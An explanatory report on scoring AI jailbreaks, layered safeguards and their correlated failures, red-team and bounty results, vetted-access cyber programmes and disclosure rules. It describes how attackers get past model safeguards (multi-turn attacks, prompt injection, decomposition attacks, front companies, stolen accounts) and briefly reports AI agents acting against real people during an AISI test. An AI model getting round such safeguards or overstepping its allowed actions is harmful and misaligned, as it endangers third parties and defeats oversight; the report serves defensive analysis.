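In July, Anthropic published a draft scale with five levels, from informational to critical, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scorer assigns the lowest level and stops. Otherwise, the scorer adds four scores to get a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow method revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness.

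By November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, had published version 1.0 of a similar framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores each criterion from 0 to 3. It treats capability gain and breadth as measures of severity, and the other two criteria as measures of likelihood. The combined rating runs from low to critical, and capability gain limits how low or high it can go.

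Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a public model write working attacks on recently patched flaws in office printers. Other available models can write only about a fifth of these attacks. The method works on several brands of printer but for no other kind of attack, and the user has to correct the model from time to time. The researcher needed two weeks and an ordinary account to find the method. The table shows the scores for this invented finding when the researcher reports it privately, and after somebody has posted it online as a program a novice can run.

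| Criterion | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Private report | Public program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Similar to the model without safeguards | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | An expert must steer it | A novice can run an automated attack | 1 | 3 |
| Discoverability | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 1 | 3 |
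| Simple total | | | 5 | 9 |

The scores of 1 and 2 are rough judgements, and reasonable people could differ by a point on several of them. They still show why the developer should hurry. The model's ability is the same in both columns, but far more people can now use it.

If a freely downloadable model learned to write the same printer attacks, the score would fall sharply because capability gain would be zero, and the finding would no longer count as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, but it would score zero now because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

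Scoring jailbreaks by how much help they give attackers beyond existing tools helps a developer decide what to repair first. A classifier that blocks help widely available elsewhere inconveniences programmers and barely slows attackers. But the scores can fall while the danger grows. Once one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models score lower because they add less to what attackers can already get, even though attackers have more help overall.

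The choice of baseline also favours the position Anthropic took in June. On Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon finding would have a capability gain of zero, so it would rank as informational. An official worried about foreign military intelligence might care more about what else the same method could make the model do. Shared criteria would not settle that disagreement unless both sides could test the method on harder tasks.

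The framework is also still a draft. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum planned to test it on various jailbreaks and was accepting comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware adds that the Forum advised against relying on it in the meantime. A shared score could reduce the arguments over severity that Gleave describes, but it would not by itself commit a developer to fixing a jailbreak by a certain date. Anthropic has promised to begin work immediately only on the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks.

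## How strong the layers are together

Every safeguard described so far lets some attacks through, so developers combine several, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This is called defence in depth. On Fable 5, Anthropic combines refusal training, classifiers and later analysis of how people have used the model. Bengio and colleagues compare such layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, which an attack can pass through only if the holes line up.

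### The arithmetic of several layers

Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of attacks. Their failures are independent if an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other attack to get past the next. In that case the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The three layers together miss 0.1% of attacks, or one in 1,000.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three layers share, so these attacks get past everything. Each layer still misses 10% in total, which means it misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. If those other failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

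s + (1 − s) × q³ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

Here *s* is the share of attacks that exploit the common weakness, and *q* is the share of other attacks that each layer misses. Together, the layers now miss about 5% of attacks, fifty times as many as before, although each layer tested alone would still miss 10%.

| Number of layers | Attacks missed if failures are independent | Attacks missed with a shared 5% weakness |
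|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

A fourth layer with the same weakness would add almost no protection, but one without it would cut the share of attacks that get through to about 2.5%, even if it missed half of all attacks. A developer can therefore gain more from a mediocre safeguard that fails on different attacks than from another good one that fails on the same attacks.

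An attacker who keeps trying different attacks would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get past three independent layers, but only about 20 if the layers share the weakness. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse it.

### Why safeguards fail together

Safeguards that learn from similar examples are likely to have the same gaps. If a developer uses one set of written rules to generate training data for both refusals and classifiers, a dangerous procedure missing from the rules will be missing from both sets of data. OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and offline measures to "decorrelate" them. This should make shared failures less common but can't rule them out.

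Safeguards can also depend on the same underlying model. Anthropic's probe, for example, checks the main model's activations for signs of harm. If an attacker disguises a request so well that the main model does not process it as dangerous, the probe may have nothing to detect. A separate classifier might still catch the request, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

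Safeguards sometimes fail together because they rely on the same information. In the file-server example, no safeguard that uses only the text can distinguish the maintainer from the criminal, however its developer trained it. Account monitoring is a valuable extra layer because it uses other evidence, such as the account's activity last week.

A second classifier can let more attacks through if the system blocks only what both classifiers flag. Astra's misuse monitoring works this way. Fast classifiers pick out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model then decides whether to block the answer. If each stage independently missed 10% of harmful content, the two together would miss 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). In exchange, the system is cheaper to run and raises fewer false alarms. OpenAI reduces the number of missed attacks by sending a message to the second stage if any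 one of the fast classifiers flags it.

Layers that make different mistakes are harder for attackers to get past, but they also wrongly block more requests from legitimate users. If any of three layers can block a request and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, users lose 3% of those requests when the layers' mistakes never overlap, but only 1% when all three make the same mistakes.

### What testers measure

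Because developers rarely publish how often their layers fail together, outsiders have to judge the whole system by attacking it. One common measure is the time or money needed to find a universal jailbreak. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers needed rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. That is an improvement, but several hours is still not long for a motivated attacker with similar skills. The UK government's announcement of the same findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that AISI found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested, and that protection varied between companies.

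In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with most of the leading developers, Davies attributes the improvement to investment in safeguards. It does not seem to come automatically with better models, since he found that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

Testers also measure the share of harmful tasks that an attacker can get a model to complete, which depends heavily on the attacker's persistence. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks on 15 models with attacks spread over several turns. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% against Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4. A few models resisted attacks better in the longer conversations, so a ranking based on single messages can be badly wrong. In another example from Bengio and colleagues, attackers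 who were given ten tries at prompt injection (hiding malicious instructions in the material a model processes) succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would have only about a 7% chance of success.

Neither measure means much without the false-positive rate, because a system that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak. In tests that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran for OpenAI, Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the gain in safety may therefore come from a stricter threshold rather than from a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

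### What it means to find no universal jailbreak

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a public bug bounty in which participants found no universal jailbreak. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, they made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that each worked for one task, and both tasks were simpler and more dual-use. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found nothing. The company 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware using Opus 4.8 behind Fable 5's safeguards, and failed.

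The bounty's 1,000 hours of testing alone do not rule out that a team of ten similar people working full time would find a universal jailbreak within about a week. If people like the bounty's participants found one every 330 hours on average, they would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. By the usual statistical standard, the bounty therefore rules out only rates higher than this. Ten people working full time put in about 400 hours a week, which at that rate would be enough to find one on average.

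More skilled attackers might need less time. Anthropic disclosed at the launch that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief initial test. Anthropic did not say how much progress, but the result suggests that specialists can find more in a short test than a mixed crowd can in a long one. Amazon's researchers then found a narrower bypass within days of the release.

Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks so slow and expensive to find that it can notice the attempts and respond before anyone uses one widely. The time needed to find a jailbreak therefore measures classifiers and monitoring together. A defence that holds for 300 hours is useful if the company bans the attacker after 20 hours, but much less useful if the attacker can spread the work over accounts that nobody links to each other.

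### Company tests and independent tests

Companies have an interest in favourable results, but they can attack their own systems harder than outsiders can. OpenAI's testers could see Astra's private reasoning and the internal policies of its safeguards. One part of their automated search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100, a processor widely used for AI. The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI says it has put countermeasures in place.

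Four private testing firms hired for the same launch found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. They had more access than ordinary users, including information about which safeguard had blocked them, but less than OpenAI's own staff. If OpenAI had published only the outside results, Astra would have looked stronger than it was.

The more serious problem with company tests is that the company decides what counts as a failure and what to publish. In June, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September, it said that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest level on the company's draft scale, so the newer statement does not rule out a serious jailbreak one level below. The change may only reflect the new scale, but it prevents a direct comparison of the two models.

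The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged Fable 5's safeguards favourably. Its verdict carries some weight because CAISI belongs to the department that had just forced the model offline. But the public knows of the verdict only through Anthropic's account, which included no test results, and CAISI reached it when both sides wanted to end the dispute.

AISI has a better public record of finding weaknesses in safeguards. It says its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Time and access probably helped, as OpenAI describes its work with AISI on biological safeguards as a continuing collaboration rather than a check before each launch, so the testers can build on what they learned from earlier versions.

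Governments cannot depend on such testing always being available. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after AI agents took actions against real people during a test, an incident it reported in August. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October.

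### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

In July 2026, FAR.AI, the non-profit led by Adam Gleave, ran the same attacks on models from four companies. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report the results in *AI Security Leaderboard* for five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of these domains.

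The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
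| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's choices worked on Grok 4.5. The differences are far too large to be due to chance, and grading errors probably don't explain them either. When the researchers checked their automated graders against human judgements, the graders missed about 24% of successful attacks but counted only 2% of failed ones as successes. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

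The zeros are less certain, because even if none of 1,000 random combinations succeeded, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that could be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. This is why the cost for the two strongest models is a lower limit. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

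Protection varied between subjects as well as companies. Ten of the expert's choices were universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3. None were on Grok 4.5, but that model did no better than its predecessor in the other four domains. In cybersecurity, a random search against Grok 4.5 would cost only about $24, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A developer can evidently strengthen its defences in one area while leaving others weak.

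The test left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are more expensive but often work better against strong defences. It used chat requests rather than long hacking tasks, and the researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. A model with no universal jailbreak, as FAR.AI defines it, can still answer many harmful requests. GPT-5.6 Sol had none, yet in SecureBio's test it failed to refuse about a third of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse. SecureBio's standard for what a model should refuse may be stricter than OpenAI's.

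FAR.AI also tests models for many leading developers, so it is not completely independent. But its comparison is more useful than the four developers' separate claims, because it applied the same published definition to every company. The results date from July, and Google, at least, has released newer models since then.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a later independent comparison that also found large differences. In tests by the safety company Gray Swan, prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and an Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, so Google's good result does not show that the company has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found. Gray Swan also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

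### Why the least protected model matters

An attacker who is refused by one model can try another. If Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 could both explain the same chemical process, the attacker would have no reason to spend $14,000 jailbreaking Fable 5 when $58 might be enough to jailbreak Grok 4.5. Making Fable 5 ten times harder to jailbreak would not affect that attacker.

Attackers have many models to choose from. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports on a study by the London organisation Tech against Terrorism, which put 627 requests that a terrorist might make to 134 models. All but two models gave some useful information. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable answer less than 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for users who claimed to be safety researchers. The low rate for declared terrorists offers limited protection, because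 an attacker can lie about their purpose, ask again and switch models. Like spreading requests over several accounts, switching models also weakens monitoring unless the companies share information.

Strong safeguards on the best models are still worthwhile, because another model is a substitute only if it can do the job. Almost any model can explain well-known chemistry, but a criminal who needs a new exploit for a well-defended browser may need one of the few models capable of writing it, in which case the safeguards on those models matter a great deal. FAR.AI did not measure how much its jailbreaks would help an attacker in practice, so its results do not show how much dangerous ability was available for $58.

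For dangers that many models can contribute to, raising the weakest defences would help more than improving the strongest. Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard under which no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks should reliably produce practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers could meet it with publicly described methods that several companies already use, including separate filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of the model's reasoning and activations.

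The standard is deliberately low, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Failing it means that a model has weaknesses its developer could have fixed with known methods. The standard would probably make casual misuse of hosted models harder, but it could do little about misuse of open-weight models, since users can run them without the filters.

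## Full capability for vetted users only

The maintainer, the hospital's tester and the criminal in the file-server example can all send the same message, so even a better classifier could not tell them apart. A developer has to find out who they are before it can treat them differently. Anthropic and OpenAI run trusted access programmes, which give verified users a version of a model with fewer safeguards.

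### Credentials instead of guesses about intent

Wybitul, who also proposed the removable modules for dangerous subjects, made the general case for such programmes in 2025. Trained refusals and classifiers already respond to context, such as a user's claim to be a security researcher, but users can invent that context. An identity check or a professional certificate is much harder to fake.

His main example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it. The second person can hide their goal by splitting the project into many ordinary questions, which is called a decomposition attack.

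Under the proposal, the developer refuses such questions by default and lets users unlock them by category. Experts in each subject decide what belongs in a category and what proof a user needs. In Wybitul's sketch for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing technique CRISPR require an identity check, and answers about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system classifies each answer as the model writes it, looks up the user's credentials, and continues or shows the user which check to complete. When the classification is uncertain, the system can allow the answer and log it for review. Commercial identity checks cost less than $2 per user.

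Wybitul argues that this can help legitimate users without hurting anyone, as long as the developer asks for credentials only for requests it would otherwise refuse. Users are no worse off, because they can still accept the refusal if they don't want to prove who they are. But an impostor who passes the check gets an answer that the developer used to refuse to everyone, which could hurt other people. Wybitul replies that the checks can be strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries, but his paper is a proposal and he did not test any checks.

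Requiring credentials for answers that anyone can now get would more obviously burden users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries to Claude. But as with Fable 5's fallbacks, most of the burden would probably fall on a small group of biologists and students. Some dangerous projects may also consist entirely of knowledge that many harmless projects need, so no category fits them.

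A credential is also weak evidence of what its holder will do with an answer. Anthropic could not have learned from a biosafety certificate whether the scientist with the chikungunya proposal meant any harm. Developers therefore keep monitoring users after giving them access.

### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as of December 2026, has the most detailed public terms. Individual applicants show a physical passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and attest that their accounts have certain protections. Anthropic then grants one of three levels of access, and in larger organisations an administrator turns on that access for particular staff.

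In the file-server example, the maintainer can apply for Defense Access on their own, from an ordinary paid account. It covers malware analysis, incident response and confirming that a flaw is real. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

The hospital's tester needs Red Team Access, which covers penetration testing and exploit development and is open only to organisations. The testing firm must show evidence of expertise, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without these can offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. The firm also needs separate approval to work for a client. The hospital receives the finished report but never uses the model.

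A criminal can also apply for vetted access, but has to supply a real identity or a convincing false one, and Anthropic can connect every later request to that identity.

Specialized Access, the top level, is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. At every level, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference, and it warns that its safeguards may block some permitted work by mistake. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so the biology classifiers would still apply to a vaccine researcher with Defense Access.

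Anthropic requires members to let it store their conversations, unless they already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's contract for its own programme forbids customers from sharing or selling access and requires them to report suspected misuse immediately. If someone misuses a customer's approved logins and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's losses, and the usual limits on liability do not apply. Customers therefore have a strong financial reason to control who uses the model.

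### How OpenAI's levels differ

OpenAI first offered vetted users its ordinary models with fewer interruptions. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced this pilot in February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Two months later, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May for defenders of critical infrastructure.

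OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same request at three levels of access. The user asked for a program that exploits a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote a working exploit and tested it, but declined to help attack a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking live sites and confirmed that it worked by taking over a local test server.

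OpenAI later compared the levels of access on requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits and bypassing logins. According to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, and with Daybreak Blue it completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Daybreak Blue makes little difference here because it removes the classifiers around the model but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI retrained the model.

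These figures reflect how often the models refuse more than how capable they are. On a harder test, in which models had to turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue beat GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limits. That changed in November with GPT-6 Cyber, which gives vetted users a more capable model as well as one that refuses less. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's statement that the new model outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse.

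OpenAI also let only a small group of testers use Astra's full cyber functions at first, and Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon. The table compares the main programmes of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | How many | Checks and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic, April 2026) | Organisations whose software many others depend on | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50, then about 150 more announced in June | Security requirements before entry |
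| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Verified individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | No default limit | Identity or business check, stored conversations |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Testing firms and in-house attack teams | Penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 people per organisation | As above, plus proof of expertise and staff background checks |
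| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Teams that test critical systems | The highest-severity techniques | Up to 25 people per organisation | As above, plus a review with the US government |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI, February 2026) | Verified individuals and teams | Fewer blocks on defensive work | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams planned in April | Identity check, automated misuse monitoring |
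| GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI, April and May 2026) | Vetted security firms, researchers and infrastructure defenders | Analysis of compiled code, penetration testing | Limited groups | Stronger verification, misuse monitoring |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Approved individuals and organisations | General models without the usual cyber guardrails | Thousands of people across 2,000 organisations and workspaces, including Red | Identity check, hardware key for individuals, monitoring |
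| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved users who do advanced research or attack testing | Specialised models such as GPT-6 Cyber | Included in the figure for Blue | As for Blue, with extra checks for GPT-6 Cyber |

### From fifty organisations to anyone with a passport

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing by how much damage an attack on them could do. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The first 50 or so members had found over 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when Anthropic announced the expansion. The new members included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications in more than 15 countries.

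Anthropic also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Glasswing had about 200 members, at most about one in a thousand of that number. The company wanted to release the capability generally but said it knew of no developer with safeguards good enough for that. Fable 5 came out a week later with its cyber abilities blocked so broadly that many defenders still needed special access.

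The requirements for access have loosened quickly since then. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program used to have a single level, which covered only Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic replaced it with the present three levels, all of which include its Mythos models. An individual researcher who passes the identity check can now use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. Glasswing members move to the top level for newer models.

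Wider access lets more defenders fix their systems, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal. Suppose that each admitted organisation has an independent 0.1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its account. With *n* organisations, the chance that at least one does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

This gives about 5% for 50 organisations, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000. The 0.1% is invented, but even if the real rate is low, a developer that admits thousands of customers should expect some of them to lose control of their access, so it matters how soon the developer notices.

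### Stolen accounts, insiders and front companies

Even a small programme can leak. People without permission reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had admitted relatively few organisations.

Both companies have since made logins harder to steal. OpenAI has required individual members to use a hardware-backed passkey since 1 September, and those without one go back to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A thief who copies a password cannot log in without the physical device. Programs often log in with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic made Defense Access customers replace these keys at least every seven days and set 15 December 2026 as the last day they could use them.

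None of this stops an employee whom the developer has approved from misusing the model. Anthropic requires background checks for its two higher levels, but relies on each organisation to attest that it has done them. Misuse is also harder to detect among professional testers than among the public, because testers request working exploits as part of their job.

An attacker can also set up a company to pass the checks. In 2025, the espionage group GTG-1002 told Claude that it was a security firm doing defensive tests, and it did not have to prove this. To get Red Team Access with the same story, it would need a registered business, certified staff and evidence of past work. Most criminals would probably look for an easier route, but a state intelligence service could register a firm, wait a year and hire two qualified testers. OpenAI concedes in its November application form, *Request Daybreak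 Access*, that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

A model with fewer safeguards can also do more damage if it exceeds an honest customer's instructions. OpenAI urges Daybreak customers to use a mode in which an automated reviewer examines risky actions before the model carries them out. According to its announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained that model to stay within the scope researchers set.

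The checks can also reject legitimate users. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes passing the identity check and still being refused. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. OpenAI's support staff reportedly said they could not escalate the case. This is one user's account, and OpenAI may have had an unstated reason, but applicants cannot correct a mistake if they are not told why they were refused. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

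### Small maintainers and local utilities

Volunteers write much of the software that large companies depend on. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford compliance contracts, while independent maintainers must deal with whatever the new tools find. He accepts that a head start for defenders is useful, but points out that everyone else will still be exposed when equivalent models become widely available.

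His criticism fits GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI first offered to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). It applies less to the lower levels, where a maintainer needs an identity document and a secure account but no corporate contract. But a volunteer who gets access still has to find time to use it and, in many cases, money to pay for it.

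OpenAI's main response is to subsidise defenders. In September, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support, a hundred times the $10 million in credits OpenAI had offered in February. It wanted defenders to use the access within about six months, and gave priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States.

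The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* says that OpenAI's commitment is credits, access and training rather than cash. OpenAI sets the price of its own credits, so the programme may cost it well under $1 billion. Credits also cannot pay for an engineer to replace an old pump controller. OpenAI does offer some practical help, including a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies such as utilities, schools and hospitals.

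Organisations that cannot run a specialised model themselves can hire a firm that can. In June, OpenAI still barred members from using their access for outside customers. By August, it was offering a partner programme through which firms such as Accenture, IBM and NCC Group use the models on clients' systems (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Because the partner keeps control of the model, many organisations can benefit without each having a login that someone could steal, but they have to be able to pay the partner.

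Some defenders who get access still find the limits too tight. The Vanguard USA relays a TechCrunch report that security researchers feel Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI's 2.0% completion rate for advanced requests supports part of the complaint. Whether attackers have the advantage depends on how capable the open-weight models are.

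### Location and government influence

Choosing members by the number of people an attack could affect makes sense when a company can admit only 200 organisations. But it favours global suppliers over the power company of a country with ten million people, because an attack on that power company could never affect 100 million. People in that country may benefit if a global supplier fixes software they use, but nobody in the programme is likely to examine systems used only there.

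OpenAI's subsidy began in the United States, and the company said it intended to extend the model to partner countries within weeks. Its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists access for NATO, the European Union's cyber agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. These recipients are allies of the United States or governments it supports, and most are rich.

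Professional credentials can add to the inequality. Wybitul warned that certificates not available everywhere could exclude legitimate researchers, and suggested approving them manually in the meantime. Some accreditations that Anthropic accepts for Red Team Access, such as CHECK and FedRAMP 3PAO, belong to British or American government schemes. But Anthropic also accepts a recent credit for finding a flaw, which a testing firm in any country can earn.

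An applicant's government can count against its application. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the legal environment and the risk that someone could compel access among the reasons for refusal. A hospital group may therefore be refused because its government can seize its logins, which the group cannot change. The concern is reasonable, since a hospital could not stop an intelligence service from using its account, but the hospital still needs protection from criminals.

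The US government has a more direct influence, because Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access in collaboration with it. Officials may know about front companies that Anthropic could not identify by itself, but they may also prefer domestic firms. Intelligence agencies sometimes exploit unpatched flaws, so a government has mixed motives when it helps decide who may look for them. Anthropic does not say in its terms whether officials can veto an applicant. The export order in June had already shown how far government control can extend, and US organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

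OpenAI has presented its approach as less selective. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026), it promised clear, objective criteria and increasingly automated checks, and said it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But according to its June help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company still weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That criterion requires judgement, and a rejected applicant would struggle to dispute it.

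The two companies also treat state customers differently. Anthropic says it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass capabilities on or put them to other uses. OpenAI counts defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's members. In September, it promised to approve every verified US government entity, including state, local and tribal governments, for Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price. OpenAI's contract forbids government users to carry out offensive operations, but an agency that defends networks may belong to the same government as one that carries them out. To enforce the ban, OpenAI would have to detect a breach from the agency's use of the model and be willing to suspend a government customer.

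## Reporting the flaws that models find to software vendors

A company can fix flaws in its own software, but many of the flaws that models find are in software that somebody else maintains. AI developers now use their own models to search other people's code for flaws. They usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes the details only after a set time.

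### From discovery to publication

Suppose that a model scans the open-source file server from the earlier example and flags the missing check on the length of file names. The flaw is still unconfirmed, so a security researcher tries to reproduce it by sending the server a very long file name. If the server crashes, the researcher grades the flaw by what an attacker could do with it. It might rate as medium if an attacker could only interrupt the service, but it would be critical if a stranger could take over the machine without a password.

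The researcher then checks that nobody has already fixed the flaw and sends the maintainer a private report, ideally with a suggested repair. The maintainer confirms the problem, writes and tests a patch, and releases a new version, often with a public advisory. The technical details are published last.

Security researchers have disagreed for years about how long to keep a flaw secret. Google (2010) summarised the arguments. Private reporting gives the vendor time to write a patch before attackers learn about the flaw. Immediate publication lets users protect themselves against attacks that may already be happening, and presses the vendor to act quickly. A compromise is to report the flaw privately and set a deadline after which it will be published.

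Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, describes the industry's convention as publishing a flaw 90 days after it is discovered, or about 45 days after a patch if the vendor releases one sooner. The 90 days give the vendor time to write a patch, and the threat of publication gives it a reason to. The 45 days give users time to install the patch before attackers can read how the flaw works.

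The convention was never universal. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, generally allowed 120 days, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022). Project Zero, the Google team that made 90 days popular, waited 30 days after a patch instead of 45. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor releases a patch on day 47 and the team publishes the details on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, the team normally published the details that day.

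Project Zero and Anthropic both start the disclosure deadline on the day they report a flaw to the vendor, so a flaw they have found but not yet reported has no deadline.

### The rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines in November 2026. The table compares their rules with OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google's Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
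| Deadline at the end of 2026 | 90 days | No fixed deadline | 90 days |
| Later deadlines | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | No fixed deadline | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Wait after a patch | 45 days, falling to 30 | No fixed period | None |
| Extra time | 14 days if the vendor is making progress | Case by case | Only in rare cases |
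| Flaws already under attack | 7 days | May publish without consent | 7 days |

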